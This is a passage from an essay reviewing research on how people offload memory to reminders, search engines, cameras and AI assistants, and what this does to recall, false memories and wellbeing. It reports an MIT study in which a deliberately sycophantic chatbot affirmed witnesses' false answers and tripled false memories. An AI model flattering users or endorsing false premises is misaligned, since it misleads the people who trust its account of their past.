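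One reason for the difference is that a person who sets a reminder already knows what they will need to remember, whereas someone who records a day has to guess which part will matter. A reminder also only has to prompt an action, not bring back an experience. Lifelogs did little to help people remember their plans, because someone who has forgotten a plan doesn't know to look it up.

The laboratory task leaves only seconds between the instruction and the action. Still, people who did better on an early version of it were slightly more likely to remember to visit a web page two, five and seven days later. Ngai and Gilbert also cite several studies of everyday life in which reminders and similar aids greatly improved memory.

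Pepper and colleagues (2022) asked people to respond to certain words while they did another task, and kept reminders at the top of the screen. The reminders improved performance only when they named both the word to watch for and the action to take. In their other experiments, reminders helped more when people had a lot to remember. The reminders did not make people worse at the other task.

So "restaurant" is a poor reminder for Ruth, the user with the vegetarian sister. "When you finish work on Thursday, ring the restaurant and confirm eight guests" is better, because it names both the occasion and the action.

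Pepper's participants could see their reminders the whole time, so the experiments did not test timing. In daily life, a reminder must arrive when the person can still act on it and is likely to notice it. *Remind Me To Check The Stove Before I Leave The House* (2026) gives the example of an accurate shopping list that is no help in the shop because it was left at home. An alarm set for 8:30 is also no help to someone who goes out at 8:00. The paper proposes that people write reminders in ordinary language and that a smart home deliver them when the situation arises. Language models are well suited to interpreting such reminders, since they can work out from the paper's title that the action is checking the stove and the occasion is leaving the house. Delivering the reminder on time depends on whether a sensor can tell that someone is about to leave.

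### Partners and notebooks

The experiments measure when people offload remembering, but not their relationship with a device they rely on every day. Of the two well-known accounts of that relationship, one treats the device as a partner and the other treats it as part of the person's own mind.

The psychologist Daniel Wegner developed the idea of transactive memory to explain how groups remember. In a couple, one partner might keep track of the children's appointments and the other of when the car needs a service, so neither has to remember both. Wegner thought this depended on people keeping track of who knows what, settling who will be responsible for new information, and working out whom to ask when they need to know something.

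The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed the extended mind in 1998. They imagined Otto, a man with memory impairment who writes important information in a notebook he always carries. In their view, the notebook does for Otto what biological memory does for other people, so it counts as part of his mind. They set four conditions: the notebook must be reliably there, Otto must be able to find things in it quickly, he must trust it, and he must have endorsed its contents in the past.

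In 2020 Richard Heersmink and John Sutton argued that the web is not a true transactive partner, because information mostly flows one way and nobody negotiates with a search engine about who will remember what. They also criticised Clark and Chalmers's conditions and thought it more useful to ask how closely a person and a tool work together. Their measures included whether information flows in both directions, how much the person trusts the tool, how tailored it is to them, and whether it changes how they think. Wikipedia scored low to medium on these measures, and Google search scored medium to high. They concluded that the web supports memory from outside the mind and is not part of it.

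In *What Role(s) Will GenAI Play in Human Memory?*, Wilson, Goodge and colleagues (2026) argue that AI assistants could meet more of the criteria in both accounts. Information flows both ways, because users can tell an assistant what to remember and it can remind them of things. It is available on a phone or glasses, answers ordinary questions, and adapts to the person. Their argument is theoretical, and they say there is still little evidence about how AI affects memory.

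Their case is good on access but weaker on endorsement. They suggest that a user endorses the assistant's memory by approving of its earlier answers. Otto did more, because he wrote each entry himself. Ruth may have liked every recipe the assistant gave her, but she never approved the note that she "prefers vegetarian food" and may not know it exists. Under Clark and Chalmers's fourth condition, this note could not count as part of her memory, although a fact she asked the assistant to save could.

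The comparison with a couple has a similar problem. Partners know roughly what they can leave each other to remember, and can complain if one of them forgets. A user can ask an assistant to remember an anniversary, but a model selects most of what is saved, and the summary the user sees may be incomplete. The user therefore has a poor idea of what the assistant has saved. The assistant also doesn't rely on the user's memory the way partners rely on each other's.

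These points matter even to someone who doesn't care where the mind ends, because people can sensibly rely on a partner's memory or a notebook only if they know what is in it.

### When the assistant makes the choice

In the experiments that let people choose whether to use reminders, participants knew there was something to remember, judged whether they would remember it without help, and decided whether to get help. An assistant that saves information and brings it up unasked takes over most of these steps. Users' confidence in their own memory, which predicts offloading well in the laboratory, then has little influence on what the assistant saves or mentions.

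This could help people who misjudge their own memory. The overconfident older adults would get reminders they didn't think to set, and people who misremember an appointment could learn of the error even if they never doubted themselves. Users may also like it, since Wilson and colleagues note that people who tried Memoro preferred the version that did not wait for a question.

But the assistant has to judge when a reminder is worth the interruption, and Gilbert's reasoning shows why this is hard. Suppose a task is worth *V* to the user, a reminder raises the chance of remembering it from *a* to *b*, and the interruption does harm equal to *c*. The reminder is worthwhile if (*b* − *a*)*V* is greater than *c*. Someone who remembers to put the bins out 95% of the time gains very little from a weekly message, while someone who remembers half the time gains a lot. People have at least a rough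 idea of their own *a*, but an assistant that reminds them every week cannot learn it, because it never observes what they do without the message.

An assistant can also carry out the task itself. *Between Alarms and Scheduling* compared people who had to remember to send an email unaided, people who had a reminder, and people who scheduled the email to go out automatically. Both kinds of help made people more confident that the email would go out on time, but those who scheduled it were judging the software rather than their own memory. Most people have years of experience with their own forgetfulness but much less with when an AI agent fails to do a task, and each update may change how often it fails.

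Cheatle and Banks (2026), in *Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate?*, found that when people offloaded work to an AI, their confidence became a poorer guide to their accuracy. They studied decisions made with AI help, so the finding may not hold for remembering appointments. If it does, people who rely on an assistant will find it harder to tell when they need one.

A survey of Chinese college students, *Development and validation of the AI cognitive offloading scale*, found a similar pattern. Students who reported handing more remembering to AI also reported depending on it more and monitoring their own thinking less. But the survey can't show whether relying on AI came first, and students who seldom check their own thinking may be more drawn to it.

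Designers could leave more of the judgement to the user. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) contrasts a shopping assistant that recommends a product "because you always choose" it with one that points out that the user disliked it at first and later reordered it twice. The paper predicts that the second approach will make people less dependent and more confident in their own memories, though the effect should be weaker when they are very short of time. Nobody seems to have tested this yet. The 2007 experiment gives some reason to doubt it, because people often preferred the quicker tool to the more complete one, and a recommendation alone is quicker to use than one with a history.

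Another advantage of reminders that people set themselves is that they know which ones exist. If Ruth has set an alarm reminding her to call the restaurant, she can forget about the call until the alarm goes off. If her assistant reminded her about the dentist last week without being asked, she may assume that it will also remind her to call the restaurant. When no reminder comes, she can't tell whether there is nothing to do or the assistant never saved the task.

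## Experiments on what happens to memory after delegation

Most reminder experiments measure whether people carry out a plan, not what they still remember after handing it to a device. Public debate about phones and search engines often confuses three claims about how saving information affects memory. There is fairly good evidence for the first, that people can remember something less well once they have saved it. There is less evidence that saving something helps people learn other things, and very little for the most alarming claim, that relying on devices gradually makes people worse at remembering in general.

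### The Google effect

In 2011 Betsy Sparrow and Jenny Liu published four experiments in *Science* with Daniel Wegner, who had developed the idea of transactive memory. Their main finding was that people remember information less well when they expect a computer to keep it, which became known as the Google effect.

Three of the experiments tested memory. In one, students typed 40 trivia statements into a computer, such as the fact that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain. Half believed the computer would save what they typed, and the rest believed it would erase it. Those who expected to lose the statements recalled more of them afterwards, and instructions to memorise them made no significant difference. In another, students learned after each statement whether the computer had saved or erased it, and they later recognised the erased statements best.

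In the last experiment, the computer saved each statement in one of six folders. Students named the right folder for about half of the statements but recalled only about a quarter of the statements themselves. Sparrow and colleagues concluded that people remember where to find information better than the information itself. But the folder test was easier. Students had to recall the statements without help, but when the researchers asked for a folder, they mentioned the statement's subject, and there were only six names to choose from.

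The remaining experiment measured reaction times rather than memory. Students answered trivia questions, then pressed a key to show whether a word on the screen was red or blue. They responded more slowly to words about computers, such as "browser", than to words such as "book". The researchers took this as a sign that hard questions make people think of computers.

This experiment failed to replicate in 2018, when a team repeated 21 social science experiments and got similar results for 62% of them, according to McGill Office for Science and Society's *Digital Amnesia Has Been Exaggerated*. Sparrow objected that the team had used a slightly different procedure. She had also run her test in 2006, with words such as "Altavista" that meant little to students by 2018. *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”* (2020) reports a later attempt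 that took her comments into account.

The memory experiments have replicated better, though not perfectly. Schooler and Storm (2021) found that people remembered deleted information better than saved information, but only if a practice round had first shown them that saving worked. People plausibly have to trust a computer before they rely on it, but Sparrow's students had no practice round, and nobody has explained why later students needed one. *Internet use, users, and cognition* (2023) again found that people better remembered statements they believed the computer had erased. It found no significant difference between recall of statements and recall of folders, so the claim that people remember where information is saved better than the information itself has less support.

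Researchers at the University of Waterloo have developed a test that is closer to everyday life. People type lists of words into a file and consult it when they have to recall the words. After a few rounds, they have reason to trust the file. In the final round, the researchers unexpectedly withhold it from some people, while others know from the start of the round that they won't have it. Kelly, Karimjee and colleagues (2025), in *Does expecting external memory support cost recognition memory?*, describe clearly worse unaided memory when people unexpectedly lose a record they were counting on.

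People who expect to have the record also make more mistakes without it. *Offloading information to an external store increases false recall* (Lu, Kelly and Risko, 2020) used lists of related words that left out an obvious one, such as "bed, rest, tired" without "sleep". When tested without their written list, people who had expected to have it recalled fewer of the real words and more often recalled the missing one. They seem to have remembered the gist but not the details. *Reduced relational and item-specific processing in cognitive offloading* (2025) reports a similar pattern. People who had expected to keep their list produced an average of 2.60 words that were not on it, against 1.15 for the others. The researchers did not test this difference statistically because there were so few errors.

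*Google effects on memory* (Gong and Yang, 2024), a meta-analysis that combined 35 comparisons from 22 articles, found a moderate average effect. But the studies it discusses under the label "Google effect" include one that compared reading exams on screen and on paper, and others that measured brain activity or people's confidence in their own thinking. The effects ranged from −0.85 to 4.38 in Cohen's *d*, which expresses a difference in standard deviations and by convention treats 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. The individual memory experiments are better evidence of whether people forget what they save, because an average of such different things reveals little about that question.

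### Photos and screenshots

Taking a photo, another way of saving something, can also weaken memory. In experiments published in 2014, the psychologist Linda Henkel had students tour a museum, photographing some objects and only looking at others. The next day, they remembered fewer of the objects they had photographed, and fewer details of them. In a second experiment, when students zoomed in on one part of an object, they remembered the whole object, including the parts outside the frame, as well as if they had only looked at it. The effect of using a camera may therefore depend on how closely people look while they use it.

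In a 2017 study by Alixandra Barasch and colleagues, people who were free to take photos during an experience later recognised more of what they had seen, but less of what they had heard, than people without a camera. These results may differ from Henkel's because she told her students what to photograph, whereas Barasch's participants chose for themselves and had to look around for something worth a picture. This explanation would also fit the SenseCam experiment, in which students remembered the moments they had chosen to photograph rather well.

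One explanation for Henkel's result is that operating a camera is distracting. *The cost of saving* (Lurie, Fabrizio and Westerman, 2025) tested this by varying how hard it was to save a picture. Students looked at artworks on a computer, believing the study was about how people experience art. They photographed some with an unfamiliar tablet and others with their own phone, and only looked at the rest. Twenty minutes later, they had to tell each artwork apart from two similar ones, so guessing would have scored 33%.

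The 38 students picked correctly for 78% of the artworks they had only looked at, 65% of those they had photographed with the tablet and 63% of those they had photographed with their phone, so using a familiar camera didn't help. In a second experiment, students got 76% right after looking, 63% after lifting a tablet and taking a photo, and 54% after pressing a few keys to take a screenshot. In a third, students got 69% right after looking and 54% after taking screenshots on their own phones. Distraction can't be the main explanation, because it should have lowered scores more when saving took more effort.

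Deliberate reliance on the saved copy doesn't explain the results well either. The students had no reason to expect to see the photos on the researchers' tablet again, yet they remembered those artworks no better than the ones they photographed with their own phones. Lurie and colleagues also cite experiments by Soares and Storm in which taking photos weakened memory even when people deleted them immediately. People may pay less attention to a thing once they feel they have captured it, whether or not they plan to look at the photo later.

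Lurie and colleagues overstate the deficit when they compare it to that of patients with amnesia and call it a form of "digital amnesia". Their students still picked the right artwork more than half the time, even for artworks they had captured in a screenshot.

However, the students may not have known what they had saved. PsyPost's *Psychologists find smartphone screenshots can cause a profound degree of digital amnesia* reports a related experiment in which 69 students poorly remembered which artworks they had screenshotted. This fits poorly with the idea that people forget a thing but remember where to find it, because some of the students forgot both.

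The results apply to some kinds of assistant memory better than others. Someone who tells an assistant to remember a recipe has chosen to save it, much like taking a screenshot, and may therefore pay less attention to it. When an assistant saves a remark in the background, the user does nothing and may not know it was saved, so the experiments give no reason to expect the user to forget the remark sooner.

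### Saving one thing to learn another

Forgetting can be useful when old information gets in the way of new. In 2015 Benjamin Storm and Sean Stone had students study a list of words in one computer file, then either save the file or close it without saving. The students then studied a second list in another file, and they remembered it better if they had saved the first.

Storm and Stone argue that saving a list helps because people can stop trying to hold it in mind, which would interfere with remembering the next one. Two further results support this. Saving did not help when the first list was too short to interfere much. The Association for Psychological Science's *Saving Old Information Can Boost Memory for New Information* reports that in the second experiment, which had 48 participants, saving also did not help when students thought the saved file might not be there later.

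The benefit therefore has the same cause as the forgetting in the Google effect, which is that people stop holding something in memory because they trust the computer to keep it. Someone who saves the minutes of one meeting before going into the next may forget more of the first meeting but learn more in the second, and most people would be better off as a result.

But the experiment lasted minutes and used lists of words. *Take a load off*, a 2023 paper on medication information, notes that researchers know relatively little about how offloading affects memory for the information people don't offload. There is no good evidence that leaving appointments to an assistant for a year helps someone learn more French. People also have to know that the computer has saved something before they can stop trying to remember it, so notes that an assistant takes without telling them are unlikely to bring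 this benefit.

### Does the ability to remember decline?

Neither weaker memory for a saved file nor better memory for the next one shows that a person's memory has permanently changed. When Sparrow's study appeared, the British Psychological Society pointed out that it had not involved the internet and that notebooks or friends might have produced similar results. The study also contained no evidence of irreversible change. There is even less evidence for "digital amnesia". According to the McGill Office for Science and Society, the phrase comes from surveys in which Kaspersky Lab, a cybersecurity company, asked people how much they relied on their phones and whether they used antivirus software.

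To show a lasting decline in memory, researchers would have to test how well people learn new material without a device, before and after a long period of relying on one. They would also need a comparison group, because memory changes with age. Few studies come close to meeting these requirements. *Smartphones and Cognition*, a 2017 review, found only limited evidence that mobile devices had any tangible effect on memory.

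One small study did find a decline in spatial memory. In 2020 Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot reported that drivers who used satellite navigation more had worse spatial memory when they had to find their own way. The researchers retested 13 of the drivers three years after the first test, and those who had used navigation more in the meantime had declined more. Thirteen people is a very small sample, and people practise finding their way by doing it. The result is a reason to take the worry seriously, but it doesn't show that people who save phone numbers become worse at remembering conversations.

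Other evidence suggests the opposite. Gong and Yang describe a randomised trial in which older people who had never used the internet learned to use it, with no detectable effect on their cognitive abilities. In 2025 Jared Benge and Michael Scullin combined 57 studies of more than 400,000 middle-aged and older adults and found that those who used digital technology were less likely to have cognitive impairment. That finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that ordinary use does serious damage, though it doesn't prove that technology protects people, because someone whose memory is failing may give up on computers.

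Recent studies of language models have revived the worry. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues had 54 people write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help. After the first session, 15 of the 18 people who had used ChatGPT could not correctly quote from their own essay, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. Brain recordings also showed weaker connectivity between brain areas in the ChatGPT users while they wrote. The quoting result need not mean that their memory had got worse, because people who let software write their sentences have less to remember. Only 18 people came back for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had written unaided used it. That is too few to establish a lasting effect.

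Two larger or more practical experiments tested what people had learned. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary school students different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those without one, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. In January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin reported an experiment with 52 software developers who had to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one.

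These are good reasons not to let an assistant do the exercises people are supposed to learn from. But the researchers tested people on material they had just practised with AI, not on how well they could later learn something else without it, so the results don't show a decline in memory ability. How the assistant helps also affects what people remember. Wilson and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI guided people through manual tasks, such as using an unfamiliar coffee machine. People remembered the process better when the AI prompted them along the way than when they only followed its instructions.

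### Who notices when the record changes?

In the experiments described so far, the saved record was correct, and people were tested on what they remembered without it. *Offloading memory leaves us vulnerable to memory manipulation* (Risko, Kelly and colleagues, 2019) examined what happened when researchers secretly changed the record while people were still using it.

In the first of three experiments, 72 students heard lists of about 20 unrelated words and typed them into a file. The screen then went dark while they counted backwards by sevens for 30 seconds. When the file came back, they wrote down the words they had heard and rated how sure they were of each. The file was accurate for the first three rounds, but in the fourth a researcher added a word to it while the students were counting.

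All 72 students wrote down the added word, but 19 of them gave it a confidence rating of zero, so fewer were fooled than the total suggests. Those 19 may have copied out the whole file because they had done so in earlier rounds. Average confidence was 79% when the word was in the middle of the list and 46% when it came first, compared with 89% for the genuine words. The researchers then told the students they might have added a word and asked them which one it was. Only 28% identified it when it was in the middle and 53% when it came first, though guessing would have given about 5%.

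The third experiment avoided the copying problem by asking 120 students about each word separately while they could still see their file. About 78% said they had heard the added word, and most of them were certain. The word's position in the list no longer made a clear difference. Students took slightly longer to accept an added word than a genuine one, so they may have found it a little odd without drawing any conclusion.

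People also came to remember the added word as genuine. In the second experiment, 40 students later took a surprise test without their file. They said that 60% of the added words had been on the final list, close to the 66% for genuine words. In the third experiment, the figures were just under 50% and 70%. Students accepted only 3% or 4% of new words, but 35% to 40% of words from the previous list, so they often confused where they had come across a word. They had seen the added word in their own file a minute or two earlier, and many were probably mistaken about its source rather than inventing a memory of hearing it. Either way, they now believed it had been on the list, even without the file.

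These students had typed the list themselves less than a minute before. Someone who checks an assistant's note months later has had far more time to forget, and didn't write the note. But an extra word among 20 unrelated ones is hard to spot because it doesn't contradict anything. A user who eats peanut butter every morning would much more easily spot a note saying they're allergic to nuts.

People become more careful if they learn that the record has been wrong. In *Reducing the Perceived Reliability of an External Memory Store Reduces Susceptibility*, Pereira, Kelly and colleagues (2022) repeated the procedure but told participants after the fourth round exactly which word had been added. They then added another word in the fifth round. Among 32 students, the share who accepted the added word fell from 94% to 72%. In an online experiment, people typed the words they thought they had seen,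 and the share who included the added word fell from 78% to 41%. Among people who weren't told about the earlier added word, it fell only from 65% to 58%.

Expecting to do without the file also made people less likely to include the added word. When the researchers told people that they would not have the file, then gave it to them anyway, 44% included the word, compared with 66% of those who had expected the file. The people who had not expected it had probably made more effort to learn the list.

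Neither measure made people noticeably more likely to reject genuine words. But the people who caught the first added word tended to be more sceptical in general. In the online experiment, they had included 80% of the genuine words in earlier rounds, while everyone else had included 93%. So some of them caught the error because they doubted more of the list.

The warning in these experiments was unusually strong because it was about a specific error in the person's own file a few minutes earlier, whereas a standing notice that an assistant can make mistakes is much vaguer. Even after this warning, two in five people in the online experiment missed the next error.

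### False memories from AI-made material

Risko's researchers altered the record by hand, but generative AI can alter records routinely, for example when a phone removes a stranger from a holiday photo or a chatbot retells an event with a false detail.

In *Synthetic Human Memories* (2025), Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues at MIT tested whether AI-altered pictures cause false memories. Two hundred people looked at a set of photos, did an unrelated task, and then saw either the same photos, AI-edited versions, AI-generated videos based on the originals, or AI-generated videos based on the edited versions. They then answered questions about the original photos. People who had seen videos of edited photos reported 2.05 times as many false memories as those who had seen the originals again, and were 1.19 times as confident in them. Edited photos without animation also increased false memories,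 but by less.

Conversation can have a similar effect. In 2024 Samantha Chan and colleagues, also at MIT, showed 200 people a video of a robbery and then questioned most of them about it. Five of the 25 questions were misleading. One implied that the robbers had arrived by car, when they had come on foot. People questioned by a language-model chatbot formed more than three times as many false memories as people who were not questioned, and 1.7 times as many as people who answered the same questions in a written survey. A week later, the number of false memories in the chatbot group had not fallen.

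Comparing the chatbot with the survey separates the effect of the misleading questions from the effect of the conversation around them. The researchers had set up the chatbot to agree with witnesses' answers, so if someone accepted the false premise, it praised the answer and added to it. This was an extreme form of sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. An assistant that questioned the premise might do no harm, or might even correct the mistake.

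In 2025, the same group ran a follow-up study in which 180 people read an article. Some then read a summary of it or discussed it with a chatbot, and some of these summaries and conversations contained false details. Misleading summaries increased false memories, and misleading conversations increased them more. An assistant that summarises a person's past and talks to them about it could create false memories in either way.

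All three experiments used material that the researchers chose and that meant little to the participants. People know more about their own holidays than about a stranger's, and their other memories might contradict an invented detail. But they also tend to trust their own records. The experiments show that AI-made material can change what people remember of something they saw recently, but not how often this happens with ordinary products, whose errors are usually accidental.

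### Losing the record, or trusting it too much

Poor memory for saved information does people little harm as long as they can still get at it. The students who forgot the words in their file could normally open it, so forgetting became a problem only when the researchers took the file away. *Let it go* describes a similar drop in performance when people unexpectedly lose reminders they have come to trust. They may have put less effort into remembering, but the paper notes that surprise, or a habit of waiting for the reminder, could also explain the drop.

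This could easily happen with an assistant. Humane's customers lost the use of their pins when the company was sold, and Google deletes older Gemini activity by default. Letting users export a copy would solve most of the problem, as would memorizing the few things that would be dangerous to forget, such as a drug allergy.

Errors in the record, by contrast, do harm while everything seems to be working, and a backup doesn't help because it contains the same errors. A more accurate assistant makes fewer mistakes, but Pereira's results suggest that people are less likely to notice a mistake if they have never caught the assistant making one before, so each remaining mistake is more likely to go unnoticed. The total harm will probably still fall as accuracy improves.

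None of these experiments shows that displaying the original source beside an assistant's summary works, although it is an attractive remedy and several products already link to past chats. Risko's students could not replay the spoken list, Chan's witnesses could not watch the robbery again, and Pataranutaporn's participants did not see the original photos beside the edited ones. In each case, a careful comparison with the original would have exposed the mistake.

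It is less clear whether people would compare the note with the original words. Kalnikaite and Whittaker's listeners used recordings less when they felt confident, and most of the people who accepted Risko's added word were certain of it. A link to the original words would therefore help least when people are confident in a mistaken note, because they are less likely to open it. Placing the original words next to the note would require less effort. If Ruth saw "prefers vegetarian food" beside her own remark that her sister was staying until the end of March, she could spot the mistake without having suspected one.

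## Studies of being reminded of the past, and of being unable to forget

An accurate record can still upset its owner, while unaided memory tends to be gentler. Konrad, Tucker and colleagues (2016), in *Technology and Reflection*, cite research in which people recalled about twice as many good events as bad ones, and feelings about bad events faded faster than feelings about good ones, a pattern psychologists call the fading affect bias. A traveller whose airline lost their luggage may remember only the beach a year later. Rereading a diary entry written at the airport could bring the anger back, or show the traveller how little the suitcase mattered in the end.

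### Writing down feelings and rereading them

*Echoes from the past* (Isaacs, Konrad and colleagues, 2013) studied Echo, a smartphone app for recording everyday experiences and revisiting them later. Users described an event in a few words, rated their feelings from 1 (negative) to 9 (positive), and could add a photo or recording. Across three trials, 44 people made more than 12,000 entries, and their well-being improved on four psychological measures.

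A comparison in UC Santa Cruz's *Total recall* helps to explain the improvement. The researchers randomly assigned 33 people to use one of two versions of the app for a month. Everyone made at least three entries a day. One group could see its entries only until the end of the day. The other group also received three old entries a day, wrote down what they now thought of the events, and rated their feelings again. Well-being rose in both groups, with no significant difference between them, and both did better than a control group that had reflected on emotionally neutral events.

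The trial supports keeping an emotional diary more clearly than rereading one. A group of 33 is too small to rule out a modest extra benefit from rereading, but the people who never saw their old entries also felt better. They had stopped several times a day to put a feeling into words. Users of an assistant that takes notes in the background don't have to do this, so they may lose the benefit.

The trials' findings about bad memories were also reassuring. Konrad and colleagues report that when Echo users looked back on unhappy events, they used more positive and accepting words, along with words such as "think" and "because" that suggest they were making sense of what had happened. Steve Whittaker, who worked on the app, concluded that pain and anger still seemed to mellow when people reread their raw accounts of them. Users asked for happy memories only, but he thought they needed some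 unhappy ones to get the full benefit. This fits older research on writing about traumatic events, in which people usually felt worse straight after writing but better in the long run.

But Whittaker's team designed Echo for people in basically good mental health, and its users had agreed to look back at things they had written for that purpose. Rereading a note they chose to write about a quarrel last week is a much milder test than unexpectedly seeing a photo of a dead relative.

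### Good memories in bad moods

The effect of an old memory may also depend on the mood of the person who receives it. Konrad and colleagues tested this with a web app called MoodAdaptor in a month-long study that 128 people, mostly in their twenties, completed. Participants first wrote about good and bad memories. They then rated their mood three times a day, and the app sent memories back for them to write about. The researchers randomly assigned people to receive either good or bad memories, either when their mood matched the memory or when it was the opposite.

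Good memories lifted people who felt low and bad memories brought down people who felt cheerful, so both moods became more neutral. People who stayed cheerful while writing about a bad memory tended to find some meaning or distance in it. People who stayed low while writing about a good memory found new faults in it, which the researchers call kill-joy thinking. For example, someone who rereads an account of a happy holiday while miserable may notice for the first time how much they argued.

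Konrad and colleagues predicted that cheerful people would gain more lasting well-being from bad memories than unhappy people. They also expected good memories to do unhappy people some lasting harm. They measured happiness, satisfaction with life, and broader psychological well-being before and after the month, and found no overall effect of matching memories to moods. Because all four groups wrote about memories, the study can't show whether writing about them was better than doing nothing.

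An assistant that reminds someone of an old success to cheer them up might therefore improve their mood for an hour but make the memory a little less pleasant. It would also have to guess the user's mood from their messages, whereas MoodAdaptor's users reported theirs.

*Resonance* (2025) describes an AI journal that suggests something to do whenever the user logs a new memory, based partly on earlier ones, and asks the user to imagine doing it. In a two-week randomised trial with 55 people, the journal lowered scores on a standard depression questionnaire and increased daily positive feelings, particularly when people were likely to act on the suggestion. Suggestions worked better when they were new to the user and referred to their logged memories.

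Of the systems tested in these trials, this one is the closest to an AI assistant's memory, and the results are encouraging. But people may have felt better because they were planning something pleasant, and two weeks is too short to show whether they would tire of the suggestions. They had also chosen which memories the software could use.

### Reminders that nobody asked for

Eric Meyer, an American web designer, lost his six-year-old daughter to brain cancer in June 2014. That December, Facebook promoted its "Year in Review" feature to him with her photo, surrounded by drawings of people at a party. Meyer wrote that nobody had meant to hurt him. The software had picked a popular picture from his year, as its designers intended, and this worked for most users. He suggested that Facebook ask people whether they wanted to see their year before showing them a picture from it. Facebook apologised.

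A few months later, Facebook launched On This Day, which showed people their posts from the same date in earlier years. It soon let users block particular people and dates. Blocking helps people who know in advance what will upset them and can bear to go through the settings. In a 2019 study of Facebook users who had unexpectedly come across former partners, Anthony Pinter and colleagues found that unfriending or blocking the person was often not enough, because the site still showed connections such as their relatives and friends.

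Nobody knows how often such features upset people, since cases like Meyer's come to light only when someone describes them. But the features have so many users that even a rare harm affects many people. Konrad and colleagues report that more than 200 million people used Facebook's Lookback videos. If the videos had distressed one user in a thousand, that would have been more than 200,000 people.

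Gulotta, Sciuto and colleagues (2015), in *Curatorial Agents*, showed 12 adults a mock email inbox that would bring back old conversations it had rated as meaningful, at unpredictable times. The example was a series of emails from the end of a relationship. One man found the idea insulting, because he forgot most things on purpose and remembered the rest the way he wanted to. A woman whose father was racist did not want a computer to analyse something she already knew. Half the participants worried that this or another of the study's mock systems could harm their well-being or relationships.

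Nearly all of them also thought that a computer's version of their past could be valuable, even where it differed from what they remembered. One pointed out that people misremember things without meaning to. But the researchers had invented the emails, and people may react quite differently to their own.

It matters whether people choose to look at old records. In *Birthday memories*, Hutmacher, Einhellig and Klink (2025) asked 40 young Germans, working at home, to reconstruct their 2019 and 2024 birthdays using anything they liked. Participants relied almost entirely on digital records, consulted them more for the older birthday, and learned things from them that they could not recall unaided. The study supports making old records easy to consult, but not showing them to people who haven't asked, since participants decided when to open a record and when to stop, and birthdays are mostly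 happy occasions.

Some designers have tried to avoid distressing users by showing them only cheerful material. The sociologist Benjamin Jacobsen argued in 2021 that when a company leaves things out, it is still deciding which parts of a life deserve attention. Echo's users also seemed to gain something from looking back at bad days, which is a practical objection to hiding them. Still, a company has good reason to show bad days more cautiously than Echo did, because its users, unlike Echo's, haven't agreed to take part in a programme of reflection.

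### Photos and messages after a break-up

Many people who want to forget something could delete the record. Sas and Whittaker (2013), in *Design for forgetting*, interviewed 24 people about what they did with photos, messages and music after a relationship ended. The participants were aged 19 to 34, according to UC Santa Cruz's *After the breakup in a digital world* (2013). Twelve deleted everything, eight kept everything, and four chose what to keep. Those who kept everything took longer to recover, while those who deleted everything often regretted being so impulsive.

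The photos may not be why the keepers recovered slowly. People whose partners had left them were most likely to resist deleting anything, and they probably had more to recover from. One keeper said looking at the pictures was sometimes sad and sometimes happy. The regrets are clearer evidence because they came from the people who made the decision, but 24 people are too few to show how common such regrets are.

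Deleting was also hard work. The couple's records were scattered across phones, computers and websites, and people had to look at each photo again to decide what to do with it. One participant kept finding things they had missed, such as an email on a computer they rarely used. Users could remove their names from pictures someone else had posted, but could not delete the pictures. Psyche's *Digital entanglement is changing the nature of breakups* describes a man who deleted the photos of his former partner, then found that his computer's backup software had kept them all.

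Even complete deletion may bring little relief. *Design for rituals of letting go* reports interviews with 10 psychotherapists whose patients had burned or buried objects, or put them in water, after a divorce, a break-up or a stillbirth. The therapists said that deleting files did not give people the same sense of release. This is their professional impression, not a comparison of patients' outcomes, but it suggests that better deletion tools would solve only part of the problem.

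Sas and Whittaker proposed a "Pandora's Box", software that would gather everything from a relationship and keep it out of sight until the owner felt calm enough to decide what to do with it. A trusted friend could control access. In 2013 this would have needed face recognition and other software that worked across many services. An AI assistant with access to someone's email and photos could now do much of the gathering, so the owner would not have to look at every picture.

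### People who remember almost every day

A few people have something close to total recall without any device, a condition researchers call highly superior autobiographical memory. Jill Price, the first known case, wrote to the memory researcher James McGaugh in 2000. She told him that whenever she saw a date, she went back to that day and remembered what she had been doing, and that this was "non-stop, uncontrollable and totally exhausting". She considered her memory a burden, though other people called it a gift.

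Elizabeth Parker, Larry Cahill and McGaugh published her case in 2006, under the initials AJ. They could check many of her memories against diaries she had kept for years. They once asked her, without warning, for the date of every Easter since 1980. She wrote down 24 dates in ten minutes, with one mistake, and added what she had done on each day. But she had found it hard to memorise things at school.

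Later cases have been more varied. In 2012 Aurora LePort and colleagues described 11 people with the same ability. These people did no better than others on most laboratory tests of memory and had more obsessional tendencies, but not all of them found their memories a burden. The actor Marilu Henner, another well-known case, treats her memory as an advantage and has written a book encouraging readers to develop theirs. Price contacted a scientist because her memory troubled her, while some later volunteers came forward after seeing admiring television programmes. Neither she nor those volunteers are likely to be typical, so nobody knows how often such a memory makes people unhappy.

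These people also form false memories, even though they remember so much of their past accurately. In 2013 Lawrence Patihis and colleagues gave 20 of them, and 38 people with ordinary memories, several standard tests for false memories. One test used lists of related words with an obvious word missing, like the lists that Lu and colleagues used to study offloading. People with superior memories falsely remembered the missing words about as often as everyone else. Misleading descriptions of photos they had seen also altered what they remembered, and some said they had watched footage of a plane crash that nobody had filmed.

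Price's experience is a useful warning about software that uses dates as triggers. *It's just my history, isn't it?* (Elsden, Durrant and Kirk, 2016) describes how journal apps can bring back an entry from "a year ago today" or from the user's last visit to a place. But Price could not turn her memory off, whereas a person who dislikes an app's reminders can usually stop them. Her old feelings also came back with the facts, while a line of text about a bad day may bring back very little of how it felt.

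### The case for deleting by default

In *Delete* (2009), the legal scholar Viktor Mayer-Schönberger argued that cheap digital storage and search had made deleting information harder than keeping it. For most of history, recording something took effort, so people forgot nearly everything and kept only what seemed worth the trouble. Bell and Gemmell used the same facts to argue for total capture.

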